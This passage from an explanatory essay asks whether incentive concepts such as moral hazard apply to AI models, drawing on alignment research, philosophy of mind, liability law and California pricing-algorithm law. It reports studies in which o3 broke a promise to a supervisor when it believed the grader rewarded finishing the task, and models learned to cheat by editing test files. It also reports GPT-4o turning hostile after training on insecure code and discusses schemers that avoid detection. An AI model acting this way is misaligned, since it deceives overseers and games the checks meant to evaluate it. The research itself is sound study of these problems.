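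The outcome then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, which include everything besides reward that makes a motive more or less likely. One influence is the text used in pretraining. Another is simplicity, since a single aim that applies everywhere may need fewer parameters than many separate habits, and it can guide a model in unfamiliar tasks where no habit fits. That favours reward-seeking and scheming as training becomes more varied. Scheming might also be more likely because many long-term goals would lead to it. On the other hand, a scheming model has to work out each time that reward serves its goal. Training may favour models that skip this step, and acting on habit is faster still. Nobody has a good way to measure these influences against each other, so the framework is more useful for identifying the disagreement than for settling it.

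It also describes where training leads if it continues long enough, and training often stops earlier. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them, as with action B. Early penalties can have a similar effect. A model that is penalised for a crude cheat may stop trying anything like it, and so never find a subtler version that would have gone undetected. They concede that the graph will not help much if such accidents of training matter a great deal.

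Developers could try to tell the motives apart by openly offering a reward. In what Redwood Research calls an "honest test", they might give a model real control over its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that developers will correct it afterwards, while a schemer should decline to avoid suspicion. But a well-behaved model would also decline, and so would a reward-seeker that did not believe the offer. Training models to pass the test would make refusals even harder to interpret, because a reward-seeker might learn to distrust such offers.

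### Experiments on reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, the researchers changed models' beliefs about the grader without giving the models any new reward. This helps distinguish incentives, which depend on what an agent expects, from selection, which depends on the rewards that a model's past behaviour received.

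The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, an OpenAI grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and the company's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. No document showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the models had no example to copy. If both copies then tended to use the style that their documents attributed to the grader, their behaviour depended on beliefs about the grader. The final version gave the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because, in preliminary trials with only one authority, models had assumed that the others would agree with it. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might have recognised a test.

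To check the method, they first trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, it did less well with the user-pleasing model, which appeared to favour the grader slightly.

They then applied it to four stages of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make its model o3 more capable, before any safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over fourteen sets of coding tasks, grew from the earliest stage to the latest. The results changed much less when the documents set users against the leadership, or either against European Union law, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

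In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. This time the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that valued honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
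|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's rate had been close to 87% before it was trained on any documents. So the documents had not taught it to break promises, and the belief that the grader rewarded honesty had nearly stopped it from breaking them. The results were similar in a second task that tempted the model to falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. They measured how far the models' use of one coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention editing test files, so learning one way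 to cheat seems to have made the models more sensitive to graders in general.

These results count against Ringer's stronger claim that a model never sees reward and so will never learn the goal of getting more of it. A model can form beliefs about what graders like without receiving a score, just as a job applicant can tailor a letter to an employer she has never met. Once its behaviour depends on those beliefs, reward can work as an incentive in something close to the strict sense, as well as changing the model's parameters.

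They do not meet Turner's test, though. Breaking the promise was a way to finish the task, and choosing a style of quotation mark did not interfere with the task, so the model did not give up the task for reward or tamper with the signal in either case. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, accompanying data revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of o3 gave an even number. But the researchers hand-picked this example. In evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 versions acted on the grader's preferences in 39% to 42% of transcripts, well below Turner's 70%.

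Caution is also warranted because the increase over time comes from a single training run, and it was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Training on documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, evidence from another company supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of graders in Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

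The beliefs about reward that a model acts on can also be wrong. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model may recognise that a test concerns its safety but wrongly conclude that obeying every instruction will earn reward, when the test calls for refusing dangerous ones. One could not predict this behaviour from the actual payoffs without knowing what the model believed about them. Even knowing those beliefs would leave the model's final aim uncertain. It might want the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, and Højmark and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish these motives.

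## The view that language models have intentions in the sense that matters

Højmark and colleagues explained o3's behaviour by its beliefs about its grader. Read literally, that explanation works only if a language model can have beliefs. Some philosophers think it can, and that it may also have desires and intentions, because having such states requires less than most people suppose. If they are right, economists could apply concepts such as moral hazard, including what those concepts assume about motives, to some models in much the same way as to people.

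### The intentional stance and interpretationism

Many of these philosophers draw on Daniel Dennett's observation that one can predict the same object's behaviour in several ways. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle work out its next move from its code or from the electrical state of the chip, but it is far easier to suppose that the program wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is a threat. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In this technical sense, "intentional" describes states that are about something, so it covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions. Frankish's *What are large language models doing?* (2024) uses "intentional action" to mean an act done for a reason, which is the sense that matters for incentives.

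Philosophers disagree about what follows when such predictions succeed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the program really is. Interpretationists hold that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman say that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*). List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes successful prediction as evidence that a system is an agent, but not as the definition of agency.

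Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and that it does not require consciousness or intelligence. But it excludes some systems that look rational in aggregate. Alchian's travellers would not count as having beliefs and desires, because assuming that they want petrol predicts where the traffic will be but not which road any one of them will take. Becker's random buyers would fail for the same reason. A trained model is a more promising candidate, since its parameters retain the effects of selection and assuming that it is rational might predict what that particular model does next.

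### Representation and action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question in two, first asking whether language models have internal states that represent the world. They argue that language models meet five conditions philosophers have proposed for this: the states should carry information, influence what the system does, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

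One example from Freire and colleagues is a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. A separate program, called a probe, could predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model played those games just as well as the others, so it was not just recalling games it had seen. Freire and colleagues add that altering the model's internal representation of the board changed its behaviour.

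A system could represent the world accurately and still have no desires, so Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether models are disposed to act. They use the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, which defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true.

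Some evidence for this view comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other, the responder, can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they divide a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as believing that a file contains an error and wanting to fix it.

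Goldstein and Levinstein still call the question open. A user sets the agent's goal, each session usually starts without memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The point about users seems weak, since employees also get many of their goals from an employer. The patchwork is a greater difficulty. It is related to the fact that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to their case.

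They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. Or a model might have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. The second reply is hard to test, because one can interpret almost any output as an attempt to please somebody. The first is more plausible, but it means there are a great many agents, most of which exist only briefly.

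List answers the objection that a language model is only a mechanism and so cannot intend anything. People are made of mechanisms too, and a correct description of someone's neurons does not make it false that she raised her arm to vote yes. List's test is whether the intention made the difference to what she did. It did if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would have raised it with that intention even in slightly different circumstances. The promise-breaking experiment with o3 tested something similar for beliefs, since it varied only what the model believed about its grader and the company's leadership.

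### A test of beliefs

If having beliefs means being predictable in the right way, researchers can measure how predictable a model is. Smolin and Wilder did this for nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

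For every case, the researchers put sixteen questions to the model separately.

| Type of question | Number | Example from the kidney cases |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Choice among five ratings or ranges | 2 | "Very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Screen the patient or not |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
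| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case costs four times as much as an unnecessary screening |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The last three types are versions of the same problem. If the probability of disease is p and a correct bet gains r points, accepting is worthwhile on average when

p × r − (1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ 1 / (r + 1).

With r = 4 the threshold is 20%, as in the other two versions. A model that had a single belief about the patient and followed the instructions would give the same answer to all three.

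Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no questions, they related z to the answers by

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α and β could differ between questions, but z had to be the same for all sixteen answers about a case. The researchers estimated α and β from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse.

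The main measure of the predictions' accuracy was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ordering 1. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the weaker ones much less. Replacing z with two numbers, or allowing a more flexible relation between z and the answers, made almost no difference. For the strongest models, predictions remained accurate in a domain or version of the decision problem that the researchers had left out when estimating the relation. Asking only for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

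The weaker models' decisions depended more on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, though Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. The strongest models came closest to the thresholds in their instructions.

These results are better evidence than the impression of a mind that people get from conversation. Freire and colleagues warn that users readily attribute understanding to a program because its language is fluent, as they did with the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, and that more fluent programs may only strengthen the illusion. That worry doesn't apply to correct predictions of answers the researchers had held back.

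But a simple risk calculator with an adjustable threshold would also pass, since one number determines all its decisions. An interpretationist can accept that the calculator has a very limited kind of belief. Others will conclude that predictability is not enough. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models believe anything. One difference is that an engineer builds the number into the calculator, whereas the language models' consistency came from training.

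The experiment also provides almost no evidence about whether models have desires. The prompts stated the payoffs, and the points had no value for the model. A strong model can evidently work out which choice scores more, but it could do so without wanting the points, just as an accountant can calculate a colleague's bonus without wanting it. None of the decisions required a plan, because each was a single, standalone choice.

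### Desires and plans

Evidence on desires and plans is more piecemeal. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a study by Gilg and colleagues that found a pattern of internal activity tracking how much a model favours a task. When the model played its usual role as an assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, a message designed to trick people into giving up passwords or money. When the model took on a malicious character, the pattern became strong for phishing. The pattern behaved as a preference should, but it changed with the character the model was playing.

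Beckmann and Butlin also describe an experiment that tested for planning. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." An internal feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line, and then influenced the words leading up to it. Beckmann and Butlin consider this representation close to an intention, because it came before the act, guided it and brought about the result it represented. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and the experiment did not test whether Claude could change its plan when the consequences changed, which an agent must also be able to do to respond to an incentive.

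*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a possible test for this, using the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner think it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing what the prompt implies about other people's beliefs and seeing whether the model adjusts. Such tests are easier to run on a model than on a dog, but interpreting the results depends on how well researchers know what the model takes to be true.

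### The argument from meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models have even the intentions needed to say something. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether she means the animal or a baseball bat depends on what she intends. If she means the animal but a baseball bat is stuck there, she has said something false. To mean the animal, she need not have thought consciously about her intention, but a thought about the animal must have led her to use the word.

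Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing similar happens in a language model. The model turns the word "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant, and it was trained only to predict which tokens are likely to follow others. They say that if it intends anything, it intends to predict a token.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the model then adjusts the numbers for a word according to the words before it, so "bat" can end up with different numbers after "cricket" than after "cave". The claim about prediction assumes that a model must aim at whatever its training selected for. Turner rejected that inference in the case of reward. Selection for predicting text might well produce a system that represents more than text. For example, some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of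 a physics textbook.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have a different reply, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it. She has still made a claim about Peano, despite knowing nothing else about him, because she got the name from people who use it to refer to him. Language models might acquire words in the same way.

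Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention may be necessary, but think it could be so minimal that there is no clear argument that models lack it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* avoids the problem by deriving the meaning of a model's outputs from its designers' intentions.

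Even if the argument from meaning succeeds, it affects some economic concepts more than others. In the usual account of signalling, a sender means to convey something, so a model without communicative intentions could not signal in that sense. But a coding agent that edits its test files has changed them whether or not its words mean anything, and why it did so still needs explaining.

### Role-play and changeable beliefs

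*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character. One can then say that the character lies or wants something without attributing human characteristics to the language model that plays it. On a related view, a model is a simulator that can produce a physician or a villain as the text requires, and none of these characters lasts long enough to be an agent.

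The comparison with acting is limited because an AI agent playing a thief can move real money if it has access to a bank account. To predict what it will do, one needs to know the character's aims. The distinction between the model and the character still matters for prevention, since rewriting the prompt might remove the character altogether, while threatening a penalty might only lead the model to act out the character's response to the threat.

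Some characters are also more stable than the simulator view suggests. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the later stages of training make the helpful assistant the default character. In an experiment they describe, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then expressed hostility to humans and gave violent advice in conversations unrelated to code, whereas a version trained on secure code did not. Later work traced the change to internal activity associated with a malicious character. Increasing that activity made models behave badly, and reducing it suppressed the behaviour.

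It can be hard to tell whether a model is playing a part or has changed its mind. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an example from a test of honesty in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was cast as a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the president. Gemini lied to the president, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing a story. On tests of this kind, Gemini nearly always identified itself correctly once it was told that it could stop role-playing.

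In another case, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. This time they found it very hard to make Gemini admit its real identity, which did not happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They think the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed. Anyone who assumed that Gemini still knew its own name would have wrongly counted its answers as lies.

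Models may have beliefs despite such changes. A patient with amnesia might also believe a nurse who told her the wrong name, and a belief that never responded to new information would be a poor one. But researchers cannot assume that a belief they find in one conversation will appear in the next. Incentives raise the same problem, because a model might take a stated penalty seriously in one prompt and treat it as part of a story in another.

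### Which entity is the agent

If language models have beliefs and desires, it is not obvious which entity has them. The same parameters serve many conversations at once, and different computers may handle successive parts of a single conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman look for the entity whose behaviour one can predict from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires. They doubt that the model as a whole qualifies, because it behaves so differently in different conversations.

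Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He identifies this quasi-agent with the thread of a conversation, even if the company switches models partway through. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares such a thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from one click to the next although no single computer contains it.

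The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the parameters link successive steps of a conversation, which he considers too little for a continuing individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results as it reads and writes, and uses them at later steps. In the rhyming example, those results carried the plan to end on "rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have to process the transcript again and might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit" instead. They therefore favour treating one model's part in one conversation, which they call a virtual instance, as the agent. They also take seriously the idea that the agent is a stable character, or persona.

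Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning for each of 30 cases in every domain, and asked for a probability five times after each line. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning came before. Answers given after one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, so the beliefs depended partly on the model and partly on the conversation.

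The choice matters for incentives because standard theory assumes that whoever decides also gets the reward or penalty. Suppose a coding agent deletes some failing tests on Monday and the developers find out a week later.

| If the agent is | A penalty a week later |
|---|---|
| The model, meaning its parameters | Can reach it through further training |
| One model's part in one conversation | Can reach it only if the conversation is still going and somebody mentions the penalty there |
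| The whole thread, including any change of model | Can reach it in the same way, but may affect a different model from the one that deleted the tests |
| A persona | Can reach it if further training changes that character |

If the conversation ended on Monday, training the model the following week is more like disciplining the employee's successor. The prospect of that training could still have deterred Monday's agent if it cared about later versions of itself, just as people may avoid debts that their children would have to pay. Whether an announced penalty deters the agent in the current conversation therefore depends on what that agent believes and cares about, whereas a penalty in training works by changing parameters that later conversations will share.

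## The view that the relevant intentions belong to people

A penalty that comes a week late can still reach a company, even if the conversation in which its coding agent deleted the tests ended long ago. The company's managers will remember the fine, and they can change the product to avoid another. Some legal scholars therefore want to aim incentives at the people and firms that build and use AI models, whether or not the models themselves want anything. (Contracts can do this too, for instance when a customer pays a company for its model's output only if the output meets a standard.)

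### Liability without intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that many laws make liability depend on what somebody intended or knew. In the United States, for example, a politician who sues a newspaper for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the newspaper knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin hold that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. A newspaper might therefore escape liability by replacing a reporter with a language model, because nobody would have the state of mind that the law requires.

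Courts already have two ways of dealing with hidden or missing intentions. They sometimes ascribe an intention, as when they treat people who knew an injury was practically certain as if they had wanted it. They also apply objective standards, which compare a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Under such a standard, a driver who was not paying attention is liable for a crash even if she meant no harm.

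Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would also ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care, in cases where a human defendant's purpose, knowledge or recklessness would normally matter. Nobody could then get a lighter duty of care by using a program instead of a person.

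Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states in order to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about online threats to show that the defendant understood the fear he was causing, because people who are afraid of prosecution may keep quiet about things they have a right to say. This reason doesn't apply to programs, because they have no such liberty.

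But a company can be cautious on a program's behalf. If it faced damages for falsehoods about politicians, it might train its model to refuse all questions about their misconduct, including those with true answers. Ayres and Balkin answer a related objection, about the public's right to receive information, by saying that courts do not excuse a malicious speaker just because others wanted to listen. This reply doesn't address the true statements that would also be lost. Their preference for a negligence standard in defamation cases helps more, since a company that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay for the remaining errors.

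Defamation is one of the two areas Ayres and Balkin work through. Suppose a user asks a language model to list a man's crimes and it invents several, with dates. Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a defectively designed product. They would not compare it to a careless journalist, because the law expects journalists to investigate their sources and language models do not work that way. Many models now search for sources before answering, but the product comparison does not depend on whether they do. The designers would have to choose training text carefully, filter harmful output, test the system thoroughly and update it as new problems appeared. They would also have to warn users, although a warning would not excuse a bad design.

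A user who publishes the list does have intentions, so the ordinary rules apply, with some additions. Someone who prompts a model for damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, acts with actual malice. Other users must take reasonable steps to check what the model wrote before passing it on.

In this example, perhaps nobody at the company intended or expected a falsehood about the man. The proposal therefore makes the missing intention unnecessary rather than finding it in people. It could still apply if Ayres and Balkin were wrong that programs lack intentions. A model with real intentions would still have no money to pay damages, and employers already pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work.

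### Treating some AI conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think courts can go further in treating a model's actions as intentional. They argue that intent in law has never depended only on someone's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to them.

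On this view, a court could treat a model's conduct as intentional under one legal doctrine but not another, and the people responsible for the model would bear the consequences. Gervais and Nay would not make the model a legal person, because nobody can meaningfully punish it and personhood might help the people who control it shift the blame. They propose that courts consider five factors.

| Factor | What strengthens the case for treating conduct as intentional | Evidence that Gervais and Nay offer |
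|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own means under a broad instruction | Their negotiation experiment, and changes of method in their programming experiment |
| Goal persistence | It keeps the same objective and adapts to obstacles | Their programming experiment |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design predictably leads people to trust it | Psychological research on how people attribute minds to things that converse |
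| Opacity | Even its designers cannot reconstruct why it acted | The way developers train models instead of programming them line by line |
| Deployment context | It operates in a high-risk field or among vulnerable people | A lawsuit over a chatbot that a company offered to minors |

In the programming experiment, an AI agent had to build a web server with a login system while the researchers' software obstructed it with four kinds of fault, including missing components and denied file permissions. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of fault occurred together than when the faults were mild. Gervais and Nay think small repairs could not work against the combined faults, so the agent had to try something quite different, such as another programming language.

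In the negotiation experiment, two agents bargained over a software licence a hundred times. They always reached an agreement, and they invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them.

Finding no changes of objective in fifty trials does not rule out a true rate of up to about 6%, and all the trials used the same task. The coding agent Claude Code designed and ran both experiments, and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. Persistence is weak evidence of motive, because training that rewards finished tasks would select for it. Gervais and Nay claim to have shown only that the agent behaved in ways from which courts infer intent in people, not that it wanted anything.

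They make better use of the evidence in discussing criminal law, where they would not attribute a guilty mind to a model at all. A person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If experiments show that agents keep pursuing an objective around obstacles, a company that gives an agent a broad instruction in a sensitive setting will find it harder to claim that it had no idea what might happen. The experiments then bear on what the company's managers knew, regardless of the agent's own state of mind.

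Like Gervais and Nay, Ayres and Balkin would ascribe intentions to programs, and both pairs also hold humans responsible. Gervais and Nay nevertheless present Ayres and Balkin as denying that AI systems can have intentions and so tracing all responsibility to humans. The two proposals differ more over what a court must establish, since Ayres and Balkin would presume intention in every case and Gervais and Nay would weigh the five factors. If courts applied Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care to crimes, a company could be guilty because of a risk it should have noticed, whereas a recklessness standard requires that it actually noticed the risk.

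### Price-fixing and the need for an agreement

Price-fixing law is a hard test for this approach because liability depends on what people have agreed. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers who independently match each other's prices do not violate it, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

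The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), an analysis of a California bill, recounts how Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every seller in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. The test works well when rivals share an intermediary. But suppose that two petrol stations each employ a different Bob, and the two never communicate. Each watches the other station's price, learns that it responds to every cut, and stops cutting, although nobody has agreed to anything.

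The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, computerised or not, that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others into adopting its recommended price.

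The first prohibition may add little, because fixing prices by agreement was already illegal whatever tools the sellers used. The rule on coercion changes more, since a plaintiff can rely on it without showing that competitors agreed with one another. The Judiciary Committee describes coercion as imposing negative consequences on someone who does not accept the price, such as a financial penalty or a less visible listing. The statute does not define coercion, and Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) predicts that the courts will settle its meaning.

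AB 325 also changes what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a case. In federal court, a plaintiff whose only evidence is that rivals' prices move together must add facts that point to an agreement. Under the new rule, a Cartwright Act complaint need only make an agreement plausible, and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs may therefore obtain the defendants' internal documents, although the law firm Cleary Gottlieb doubts that the difference from federal law is large. Plaintiffs who allege an agreement must still prove it.

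| Situation | Position under AB 325 |
|---|---|
| Rival sellers agree to follow the prices that shared software recommends | Prohibited |
| A software company penalises sellers who reject its recommended prices | Prohibited if the penalty counts as coercion |
| Rivals separately choose the same software, without agreement or coercion | The software may be a common pricing algorithm, but neither prohibition applies |
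| Each rival uses its own software, and the programs separately learn to keep prices high | Probably outside the new provisions, because there is no shared algorithm and no agreement |

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the final bill, supports the last row. It states that businesses with their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected" and that public competitor data counts as well as private data. Morgan Mitruka suggests otherwise in SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*, which places two earlier disputes outside the new law partly because the software did not pool rivals' confidential data. The official reading seems better because the statute refers simply to "competitor data". The result in those disputes might still be the same, because the plaintiffs would have had to show an agreement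 or coercion.

A lawsuit over Californian petrol prices may show how far the new provisions reach. In June 2026, drivers sued Kalibrate, which makes fuel-pricing software, and station operators including Marathon and Circle K, as Rico (2026) reported for the Associated Press. According to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices*, the plaintiffs allege that stations using the software charge 6 cents more than others, and up to 30 cents more where many stations use it. If so, that would be good evidence that the software raises prices but weaker evidence of an agreement, since programs that had separately learned to avoid price cuts might produce the same pattern.

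Legislators considered a broader rule that the final text omits. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 325* (2025), the bill as of late August 2025 would also have covered a business that used a common pricing algorithm and knew or should have known that it was participating in a price-fixing scheme. This was close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend. It still would not have covered the two petrol stations, because it too applied only to shared algorithms.

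Mitruka warns that liability based on awareness could encourage firms not to find out what their programs do. A "should have known" rule partly guards against this, because a firm that avoided an obvious test could still be liable. It is harder to answer Mitruka's other objection, that courts may be unable to decide what a firm should have known when similar prices can result from either competition or coordination.

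California has since adopted another law that covers more than agreements, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It allows the attorney general and district attorneys to sue individual businesses for anticompetitive conduct, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026). It is uncertain whether a court would find that a shop had engaged in such conduct if its program had learned to keep prices high.

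### What a liable firm still has to predict

If the law makes a firm pay for the harm its model causes, the firm is in the position of the agent in the hidden-action model. Suppose a safeguard costs c a year and reduces the chance of having to pay damages D from p0 to p1. It is worth buying, on average, if

D(p0 − p1) ≥ c.

A firm that is liable for harm caused by its model should buy a safeguard if it reduces expected damages by more than it costs. The condition for a bonus to induce effort has the same form. Suppose the firm would pay $5 million in damages and the safeguard costs $200,000. If the safeguard lowers the chance of harm from 10% to 4%, it saves an average of $300,000, so the firm should buy it. If it lowers the chance only to 8%, it saves $100,000, and the firm does better without it. Liability gives the managers a reason to find out how much the safeguard lowers the chance,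 but that depends on how the model responds to it.

Changing the legal standard does not remove the need to understand the model. Under a negligence rule, both the court and the firm need some understanding of it, because the court has to decide which harms a reasonable designer would have foreseen. Under strict liability, the firm pays however careful it was, so only the firm needs that understanding. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance where fault is too hard to prove, but an insurer would need to estimate the risk to set a premium.

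Firms know fairly well how to prevent price-fixing by their staff: they can forbid employees to discuss prices with rivals and dismiss those who do. Cleary Gottlieb advises businesses to ask what competitor data their software uses, whether competitors use it too, whether anyone has talked to them about it, and what internal emails say. Such questions might uncover an agreement between people, but not a program that had learned by itself to stop undercutting rivals. To find that, someone would have to study how the program sets prices, perhaps with an audit based on swap regret. This measures how much more a seller would have earned by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. The firm could then retrain the program with a different reward or hide rivals' prices from it, but whether its prices would fall depends on how it learns.

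## Whether incentive schemes work on a learner that does not reason

An incentive scheme here means a rule that ties an agent's payoffs to its actions, whether or not the agent foresees those payoffs. The effect of any such scheme depends partly on how the agent learns. Economists usually predict the effect by assuming that the agent works out its best action. Many learning algorithms instead keep a running total of what each action has earned, or would have earned, and choose the more successful actions more often.

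Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, argues that economists can use "no regret" to predict what algorithms will do, just as they have long used rationality to predict what people will do.

### Regret and swap regret

Suppose a learner chooses one of k actions in each of n rounds, and finds out after each round what every action would have paid. Let aₜ be the action it took in round t, and uₜ(a) the payoff of action a in that round. The learner's regret per round is

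regret = (1/n) × [max over a of Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)],

where Σ adds up all the rounds. If the learner earned 600 over 1,000 rounds and the best single action would have earned 650, its regret is 0.05. A no-regret learner is one whose regret approaches zero as the rounds go on, whatever the payoffs turn out to be.

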